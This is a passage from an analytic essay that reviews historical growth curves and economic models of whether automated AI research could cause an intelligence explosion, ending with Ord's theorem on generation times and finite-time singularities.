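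His two curves show how long a limited process can look like an unlimited one. In 1900, the curve that goes to infinity was only about 2 per cent above the curve that peaks at 8.23 billion and then declines. In 1960 it was 9 per cent above, not much more than the typical 7 per cent scatter in von Foerster's data, so a careful statistician could hardly have told the two apart at that time. By 2000 the difference was 44 per cent.

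### S-curves that look like exponentials

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, makes this objection about growth in general. An S-curve, or logistic curve, describes a process whose growth depends on both how far it has come and how far it has to go, as when rabbits fill a fenced field. The curve starts almost exactly like an exponential, is steepest at the halfway point and levels off at a ceiling.

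Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated when an S-curve becomes visibly different from the exponential that matches its early growth. The exponential is 11 per cent too high when the S-curve has reached 10 per cent of its ceiling, a third too high at a quarter of the ceiling, and twice the true value at the halfway point. In Modis's historical example, an exponential fitted total American oil production well from 1859 to 1951, then fitted steadily worse as the S-curve bent away.

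This shows that a long exponential run is not evidence against a ceiling. Modis also wanted to show that the ceiling is close. He argued that a technology cannot seriously affect society until it has completed about a tenth of its growth, so one that already matters a great deal can grow by at most another factor of about ten or fourteen.

His own forecasts count against this. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off. His latest data point, an Intel chip from 2012, had about 3 billion transistors, while Apple's M1 Ultra of 2022, made of two joined chips, has 114 billion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33 per cent of the population within ten years, though he allowed for later growth in Africa, China and India. By 2022 about two-thirds of the world's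 population was online. The ceiling is estimated by fitting a curve to the data, as is the date at which a curve becomes infinite, and early data give equally poor estimates of both.

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but says a new one takes over as the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. In *there will be no singularity extended* (2011), Modis replied that slow periods separate these curves, so a chain of them cannot produce runaway growth. Computing fits this argument poorly, since its overall trend continued through several changes of technology without a long lull.

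*The Economist* mocked this kind of forecasting in March 2006, when Gillette had just brought out a five-bladed razor. The second blade had taken seventy years to arrive, and later ones came faster and faster. Improbable Research's *Infinitesimal razor blades* (2006) quotes the forecast that a power law would put the 14-bladed razor in 2100, but that the recent burst of innovation suggested "it may be a hyperbola". The blog post *waiting for the razor blade singularity* reports that the hyperbola gave infinitely many blades by 2015, and notes that razors had been stuck at five blades for nearly five years. A hyperbola can fit five data points very well, but the fit doesn't show whether there is demand for a sixth blade.

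### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's best-known charts, in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), use lists of important events rather than a count such as population. The events range from the formation of the Milky Way through the first life and the first tools to the discovery of DNA's structure and the computer. For each event, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one, on axes where each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking from billions of years to decades.

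Kurzweil described this acceleration as exponential. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) showed that it is hyperbolic. He converted the gaps between events in one of Kurzweil's lists into rates of events per year and found that the rate is almost exactly 2.054 divided by the number of years left before 2029. The formula gives about one major shift per thousand years around the time of Christ and one per century around 1829. Its fit to the list has an R² of 0.999, where 1 means no error. A list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled from other sources gave 2027 instead of 2029.

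These dates are close to each other and to von Foerster's. Korotayev takes this as a sign of a real regularity in the evolution of complexity, but there are good reasons to doubt that.

These curves depend on which events are chosen. The biologist PZ Myers complained that many of the early evolutionary events on Kurzweil's chart were arbitrary. People also remember and record the recent past in much more detail. A historian who lists a dozen turning points since 1700 may list only two or three for the whole Stone Age, and a biologist may list one for a billion years of single-celled life. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber warned that this difference in memory might make history seem to accelerate when it doesn't.

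The choice of events and axes can produce a straight line by itself. Suppose a list includes one event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion, one from a hundred million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is then nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, and the line leads to a singularity at the moment the list was made. A list made the same way in 1500 would have given a singularity in 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection in 2006, pointing out that such a chart always puts the singularity "now".

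Korotayev's dates fall a few decades after the lists end, so they are not quite a case of "always now", but they depend on very little evidence. Moving the singularity date by a century changes the interval between it and an event a billion years ago by one part in ten million, which makes no visible difference to the fit. Nearly all the information about the date therefore comes from the last few entries. If those are a few decades apart, the fitted singularity will fall a few decades after the last of them. It is not very surprising, then, that two lists made around 2000 both give dates in the late 2020s.

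Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked events to suit his case by plotting events from fifteen independent lists together, and they again fell along a straight line. This shows that he had not picked them that way, but the lists still share a bias because all their authors lived in recent times.

Part of his data came from Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from it. The blog post *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* describes how Modis merged the opinions of thirteen sources, including himself, into a list of "canonical milestones". He thinks the rate of change follows an S-curve that was steepest around 1990. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he checked his first forecast about twenty years after making it. He says an exponential trend would have brought milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His S-curve puts the next milestone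 around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology.

The check is weaker than it sounds, because Modis also decides what counts as a milestone. Someone writing in 2050 might well choose the neural networks of the 2010s, which made today's AI possible. Without an agreed way to count events, no one can clearly refute either Kurzweil's trend or Modis's. Korotayev, unlike Kurzweil, does not expect runaway change. He thinks the late 2020s are more likely to be an inflection point, after which the pace of global development slows.

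### Population, ideas and economic output

Economists have better measures than milestones and a clearer idea of why growth might speed up. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) used population estimates that go back a million years. As Ord summarises it, Kremer found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is the relation behind von Foerster's curve. Kremer's explanation is that more people have more ideas, everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, and better technology feeds more people.

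Kremer also had a test that did not depend on the shape of a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more technology, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500 the Old World had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This is evidence for the mechanism itself, though the sample is only five regions, which differ in many other ways. In Kremer's account, the acceleration stops before reaching infinity because people have fewer children once they become rich enough.

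Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long stretches of steady exponential growth with sudden jumps between them. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years once they farmed and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Farming made growth about 280 times as fast, and industry made it another 60 times as fast. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson expected the economy to double at least every quarter and possibly every week, and he thought intelligent machines were the likely cause.

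Growth in this model never reaches infinity at a finite date, because every period is exponential. The model also gives no date that can be read off a curve, and its estimate of the next jump's size is based on only two earlier jumps.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the most careful of these fits. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky run of inventions, push it up or down. Roodman inferred the strength of both effects from estimates of world output between 10,000 BCE and 2019, then simulated many possible futures. In the median path, world output reached infinity in 2047.

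A model with shocks has an important advantage over von Foerster's, since it gives a spread of dates and shows how unlikely actual past growth was under the model. Roodman found that growth was faster during the Industrial Revolution, and slower in recent decades, than the model predicted from earlier data. Both errors suggest that something is missing from the equation. The spread of dates accounts for chance and imprecise estimates but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, and the same is true of von Foerster's margin of five and a half years.

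### The trouble with ancient figures

All these long-run fits rely on estimates for periods when nobody recorded the numbers. The oldest population figures come from scattered archaeological finds and assumptions about how many people an area of land could feed. Published estimates of world population in the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million. Estimates of ancient output are even less certain, because researchers usually multiply a population estimate by an assumed income close to bare subsistence. So in a fit to 12,000 years of output, the data from before the last few centuries are mostly population guesses.

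The choice of population estimates affects the shape of the curve. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, well below that range. He and his colleagues reported a close fit to the estimates in print in 1960. Yakovenko's slower pre-1700 curve, based on modern reconstructions, gives about 190 million for the same year. If the ancient population was larger, growth between then and 1700 was slower, so more of the total acceleration has to come from the Industrial Revolution.

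In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that the early data are much too unreliable to show steady acceleration over thousands of years. Slow growth followed by one great jump in the last few centuries could explain most of what is solidly known. If growth has always sped up as the economy got larger, history gives reason to expect a further speed-up, but if it sped up because of one or two unusual transitions, a forecast of another needs a separate reason, such as AI.

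### What the curves are still good for

Ord thinks a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date should be judged by whether it describes a long period before that date better than equally simple alternatives and helps to explain that period. Von Foerster's formula does well on this test over centuries. Projecting the 1950s growth rate of about 1.9 per cent a year back from 1960 gives a world population of only about twenty people in the year 960. The formula gives 180 million, which is too low but within a factor of two of modern estimates.

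A curve that best fits the past thousand years can still predict the next sixty poorly. For the first few decades after 1960, the formula did no better than exponential growth, and later it did much worse. Growth of 1.9 per cent a year from 1960 gives 5.3 billion people in 1990, which is right, and 9.3 billion in 2020, whereas the formula gives 26.6 billion.

Ord also points out that physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a useful sign of where the model must fail and new behaviour must begin. For example, von Foerster's formula implied that at the start of 2025 the population would be growing by 53 per cent a year, which would require more than two births annually for every woman of childbearing age. Population growth had to depart from the formula long before then. Yakovenko similarly argues that the hyperbola was bound to fail once the time over which the population grew substantially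 had shrunk to about a human lifespan. That lifespan corresponds to the generation time in AI.

The date at which the fitted curve reached infinity was therefore a reasonable warning that growth would change its character before 2026. It did not show when the change would start, which turned out to be the late 1960s, or that growth would slow down. Roodman similarly took the infinity in his own model as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run, not as a forecast of infinite output.

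Kremer's mechanism also suggests why the slowdown might not be permanent. More people had more ideas, and more ideas supported more people, until families grew richer and began to have fewer children. AI systems that can do research would restore this feedback loop, because a growing economy can pay for more chips to run them on. Whether growth would then speed up again depends on the returns to research, and the population record since the year 1 contains very little information about them.

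## Growth equations and estimates of how strong the feedback is

Most models of AI progress express the returns to research as an exponent in a growth equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing it needs to reach a given level of ability. The left-hand side is how fast A rises, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, determines how the speed of research changes as the AI doing the research improves.

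If r is 1, software that is twice as good improves twice as fast, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. As A rises, the percentage growth rate increases if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1, though even then A never stops rising. The table shows four cases in which A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
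| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 | infinite |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 | no value |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite | no value |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | no value | no value |

With t in years, the solution for r = 0.8 is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, and for r = 1 it is A = e^t. For r = 1.2 it is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, which becomes infinite in year 5, when the bracket reaches zero. For r = 1.5 it is A = 1/(1 − 0.5t)^2, which becomes infinite in year 2. With these starting values, A becomes infinite at year 1/(r − 1) for any r above 1. At r = 1.2, the first doubling takes about eight months and each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before.

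It is hard to tell from data whether an exponent close to 1 is above or below it. At r = 1.01, A reaches infinity in year 100, while at r = 0.99 it never does, yet after five years A is 169 in the first case and 132 in the second. Progress can also be fast with an exponent below 1. At r = 0.8, the software gets 243 times better in ten years.

### Where the exponent comes from

The equation is a special case of a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, progress depends on the amount of research labour, L, as well as on the level of technology:

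dA/dt = cL^λ A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some tasks have to wait for others. At λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers raises progress by 41 per cent.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the technology advances. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find, and a team of fixed size produces the same percentage growth each year. If β is 1, the same team adds a constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. When Thorstad objects that good ideas get harder to find, he is in effect claiming that β is large.

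Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the stock of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, since software that needs half as much computing lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Replacing L with C × A gives:

dA/dt = c(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = cC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. The derivation treats better AI purely as more AI, and it assumes that a gain in training efficiency brings an equal gain in the efficiency of running models.

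Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β, called the return to research here, from historical data. When a technology has grown at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency doubles 1.2 times for every doubling of effort, the ratio is 1.2. Forethought's researchers also call this ratio r, which makes it easy to confuse with the exponent in the growth equation. The two numbers pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ.

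A record of steady growth gives only the return, λ/β, which does not determine the speed of an explosion. A return of 1.2 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which makes the exponent 1.1, or from λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, which makes it 1.02. With the starting values in the table, A would reach infinity after ten years in the first case and fifty in the second.

### Has software improved faster than research effort has grown?

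Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the pace of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers in the field. They measured progress by collecting estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given result has fallen.

| Type of AI | What became more efficient | Time for efficiency to double |
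|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Training | 16 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 | Running | 15 months |
| Translation | Training | 4 to 6 months |
| Go | Training | 4 months |
| Dota, a video game | Training | 25 days |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Training | 8 months |
| Language models, from late 2021 | Running, per dollar | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models. The research organisation Epoch AI's eight-month estimate is probably too slow because it leaves out improvements in post-training and in the programs around the model. The 3.6-month estimate is probably too fast because it also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on about six months for both training and running, and concluded that software efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which puts the return above 1.

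The margin is not large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. If efficiency doubles every six months, that growth implies a return of between 1.3 and 2. But Epoch's 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time of training efficiency is 5 to 14 months, and at 14 months the return is only between 0.5 and 0.9.

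Some of the progress in those years came from researchers having more and more chips for experiments. If chips and researchers grew at the same rate and contributed equally to progress, the return to research labour alone is half as large, roughly 0.6 to 1 instead of 1.3 to 2. An upward adjustment may be just as important. Eth and Davidson point out that efficiency figures leave out new abilities, such as following instructions or reasoning step by step, which may have mattered more than doing old tasks more efficiently.

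Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted the historical estimates for the role of chips and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. They estimated that the return is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They spread the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58 per cent of it above 1. Their reported chance of about 60 per cent that progress keeps accelerating therefore follows directly from the range and distribution they chose.

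### Simulating a software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden used this range to simulate what might happen after AI takes over all AI research at a company. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as the person but thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They hold the number of chips constant and allow no pauses for people to check the results.

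The simulation depends on three quantities, including the return to research and the initial jump in the speed of software progress. This speed is estimated to jump to between 2 and 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8, which is far below 900 because experiments still need chips. The estimate is based partly on a survey of only five AI researchers, whose answers for the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20.

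The last quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first fully automated researchers would need about 10,000 times as much computing to learn as a human brain does, and they expect that software could also improve beyond human efficiency. Their estimate of the total improvement is between a million times and ten million billion times (6 to 16 factors of ten), which they admit involves a fair amount of guesswork. In the simulation, the return falls a little with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so software never becomes infinitely good.

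They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of runs, software alone produced more than three years' worth of AI progress within one year, measured at the recent pace from software and chips together. In about 20 per cent, it produced more than ten years' worth. Three years' worth is roughly the progress from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, to the first ChatGPT.

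Much of the 60 per cent depends on the initial jump rather than on later acceleration. At the median, the jump makes software progress eight times as fast. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress, so even with no further acceleration, a year at that pace would bring four years' worth of overall progress. The ten-year result is harder to reach without runaway feedback, because it generally requires a return that stays favourable for a long time and limits more than ten orders of magnitude away.

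Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much weight on the exact numbers. They expect it to understate the chance of extreme outcomes in either direction, because it leaves out the possibility of a radically new approach to AI and the possibility that the present one stops working soon after full automation. They think progress could easily be three times as fast for a year and might be ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a new approach.

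### The compute bottleneck

A research team with 900 times as much labour and no more chips could think of far more experiments than it could run. How much this matters depends on whether labour and computing are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, researchers can make up for scarce computing by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If they are complements, each is of little use without the other.

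Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a company shifts its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. A common formula for total research effort, R, with equal weight on labour, L, and experimental computing, E, is:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows how research effort changes when computing stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 900.

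| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 450 | no limit |
| 1 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 16 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

With any elasticity below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort. As effort approaches that limit, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, the feedback from better AI weakens, and growth slows again. An explosion might still go a long way before that happens. At an elasticity of 0.9, effort can rise at most 512-fold, while at 0.5 nearly all the possible gain comes from the first few doublings of labour. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity at exactly 1, where adding labour can raise effort without limit, and they acknowledge that this assumption is important.

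Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the mix of researchers and computing changed with relative prices. In one of the two specifications they fitted, labour and computing were substitutes, and in the other they were complements.

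The specifications give different results because they count computing differently. The first counts all research computing equally. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, laboratories bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. The second counts how many experiments a laboratory can run near the size of the best current models. Those models grew so fast that each full-size experiment became more expensive. If a laboratory has 100 times as much computing per researcher, but its leading model also takes 100 times as much computing to train, it can run no more full-size experiments per researcher than before. By this count, the number of experiments stayed roughly in proportion to the number of researchers despite the change in price, which looks like complementarity.

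The disagreement is partly about how large experiments need to be. The first specification is closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from small trials, and the second is closer if they have to test ideas at nearly full size. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether the need for experimental computing rises with the size of the final training run.

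Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. This reply holds for experiments that reproduce a given level of performance, because the computing needed for that level keeps falling. It is weaker if researchers have to test each new idea in a training run that uses as many chips as the last one.

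There is also evidence that past progress in algorithms depended on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that improvements in pretraining algorithms have raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, the size of the training run would limit how much better algorithms could help, so with a fixed stock of chips, progress would eventually stop however clever the AI researchers were. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. If the stock of chips were fixed, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on larger runs.

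### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and eight co-authors published the most direct test of the feedback in September 2026. They ask whether better AI is enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

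- the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 per cent rise in AI capability
- the percentage rise in AI capability from a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency

Economists call such a percentage response an elasticity. The strength of a loop with several steps is the product of their elasticities, so one weak step can offset two strong ones.

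Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They base the assumption about effort on staff and experimental computing, which have each grown at about that rate. Because efficiency and effort grow equally fast, the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into one score. From past models, they estimate that gaining one point on this index takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.

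With a return of 1, making software 15 per cent more efficient also makes further progress harder, so keeping the same pace takes 15 per cent more research effort. On these figures, a one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent for the next point to come as quickly. If it raises effort by more, progress accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort rises, so they make a rough calculation from the experience of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points,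 that is a gain of about 9 per cent a point. For the gain to reach 15 per cent a point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues consider even 9 per cent too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Labour is also only one part of research, so faster engineers raise total research effort by less than their own speed-up. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

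That conclusion is fragile, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Researchers got little help from early models but get a lot from recent ones, so some recent rise is likely, though nobody has measured it.

The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when post-training and all other improvements are counted. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. But research effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI models writing code internally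 had risen 100-fold in six months. If that counts as a large rise in effort, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

The analysis so far leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model, where it adds to the software loop and could raise the total above 1 even if software alone falls short. They did not estimate the revenue loop, because that requires five more elasticities, but they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

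### Naam's estimate and the replies to it

Later that month the technology writer Ramez Naam used the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and concluded that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a gap of less than a factor of two, although they regard their figure as generous to AI.

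Naam relies heavily on data from OpenAI, which he summarised in a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026). He reports that, per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their scores on coding tests had suggested. Naam takes this as evidence that a very large increase in AI activity produces a small increase in useful research.

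The choice of measure makes a large difference. A fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points on the capabilities index is 9 per cent a point, but a 1.6-fold gain would be only 3 per cent, a fifth of the threshold. Neither measure is very good. Engineers' own estimates are probably too high. A count of experiments does not show whether AI helped researchers choose better ones, and a company short of chips could not run many more however good its AI became.

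In his second essay, Naam also questions whether running more AI systems in parallel helps as much as the growth models imply. He finds that extra agents let a group solve many problems faster but do much less to help it solve harder ones, and that the gains on harder problems may stop altogether. In Jones's equation, λ is constant, so the tenth doubling of the workforce raises progress by the same percentage as the first. If Naam is right, λ falls as the number of agents rises, and a million copies of a model would speed up progress far less than the equation suggests. His evidence comes from experiments with much smaller groups of agents than the millions or billions he considers.

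He calls the 5-to-10-fold figure a tentative calibration and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He thinks that even fully autonomous AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns, and that the loop will probably need new conceptual breakthroughs to become self-sustaining.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view by studying research spending. According to Smith's summary of their work in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI progress has sped up, but each unit of it costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Rising costs alone don't rule out an explosion, since λ can still be larger than β.

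The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the most prominent case for the opposite view, though he was answering sceptics in general rather than Naam's calculation. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He draws an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving, in 2026, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems with million-dollar prizes. He thinks AI improves this quickly wherever a computer can check its answers, and that AI research is such a field.

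Critics replied that someone first has to turn a vague goal such as general intelligence into a score that AI cannot cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel offers several such scores, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is the direct aim of pretraining, and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that methods developed for one narrow purpose often turn out to be general. Researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, and it now produces many kinds of text and images.

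Another objection is that AI progress comes mostly from better data, which AI researchers might not be able to produce by thinking. Patel partly agrees. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than the model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which is ordinary machine-learning research that AI could take over too.

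These replies are strongest against the idea that AI will remain poor at research. They provide little evidence about β, because Patel's comparison with mathematics doesn't show how quickly improvements to AI get harder to find. Naam estimated how much the models of 2026 added to research, which may be a poor guide to how much models that can do all of it would add. He also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. By November, METR had reported an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that most of it was due to AI.

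### Why past returns are a weak guide

A shortage of data affects every estimate. AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outside estimates of the computing used to train models have been uncertain since 2024. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues depends most on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and that number comes from one company's survey of its own engineers.

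Even with better data, researchers would still have to choose an equation. A growth equation with a constant exponent above 1 leads to infinity because its author has assumed that returns stay the same at every level of technology. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a real acceleration could be a temporary spurt. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive steps in training, progress might be very fast at first, but total efficiency can at most double because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. A program that already runs chips at half their maximum speed can likewise improve by at most a factor of two. Measurements taken during the spurt would show accelerating returns until the spurt ended.

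The historical figures also describe human researchers improving software much weaker than today's, so they don't measure how hard the next improvement is once AI has surpassed people at AI research. Returns could be higher than in the past if greater intelligence opens up kinds of improvement that people would never have found, or lower if people have already found most of the large gains. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects some of this uncertainty, but past data cannot show whether the range is wide enough.

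An experiment could reduce uncertainty about bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much research labour and computing each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

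The standard equation also treats improvement as continuous, so each gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next. It leaves out the generation time, which Ord considers pivotal and which includes the months a company may need to train a new model.

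## Models that count the time each AI generation takes

In a real company, a new idea has to go through experiments, training and testing before it results in a better AI researcher, and until then the old AI keeps working at its old speed. The equation dA/dt = kA^r instead assumes that feedback is instant. In his August 2026 paper, Ord worked out how the delay affects an intelligence explosion, including how quickly the generation time has to shrink for capability to reach infinity by a finite date.

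### Growth that arrives in steps

Ord's example of a feedback loop is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, so the noise grows in steps of that length. People often don't hear such short steps, and a smooth curve describes the growth well enough. Many feedback loops in AI research take months or years, so their steps may matter a great deal.

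In a stepwise model, capability after the next trip round the loop equals present capability plus a gain that depends on it:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Here n is the number of completed trips and f is the gain from each one. Suppose the gain is A². In the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with time in years and A starting at 1, capability becomes infinite after one year. If the gain arrives once a year instead, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. If the gain is A²/12 each month, capability is 6.9 after a year and about 5.9 million after eighteen months. Shorter steps bring the result closer to the continuous curve, but capability remains finite at all times for any fixed step length.

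If each AI generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many generations can be completed before any given date, whether the generation time is fixed or varies. For example, a loop that always takes at least a week cannot repeat more than 52 times in a year.

Ord compares this to compound interest. A bank that pays interest daily gives savers slightly more than one that pays the same rate annually, and more frequent payments bring the total closer to a definite limit. With super-exponential growth, compounding more often makes a much larger difference. A singularity requires gains to compound infinitely many times before a set date, and a continuous equation assumes they do. All super-exponential growth under dA/dt = kA^r therefore leads to a singularity, while growth in steps of fixed length never does.

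### Ord's theorem

Generation times need not be fixed, since better AI might also make the next generation quicker to build. Ord therefore lets both the length of each generation and the gain from it vary. His theorem is that capability reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains add up to infinity.

He calls these the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes put infinitely many steps into a finite time, and the boundlessness condition.

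The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make capability infinite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability stays bounded, however many generations there are. If the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish within that total time, and capability passes every finite level before that time is up.

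The gains can shrink from one generation to the next, provided they don't shrink too fast. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, because their sum grows without limit. For the same reason, generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on are too long for a singularity, and would have to shrink slightly faster.

Ord gives two examples to show that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose that the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability becomes a number with 620 digits in just over two years, but it never becomes infinite, since even ten years contain only about 12,000 generations. Now suppose that the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability then becomes infinite after about 101 years, although by year 100 it has risen only about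 500-fold.

The word "singular" describes how a curve ends, and you can infer little from it about how fast the curve rises before then. Someone worried about the next few years would much prefer the singular process in this pair.

Ord also warns against using doubling time in place of generation time. Doubling time combines the length of a generation with the size of its gain:

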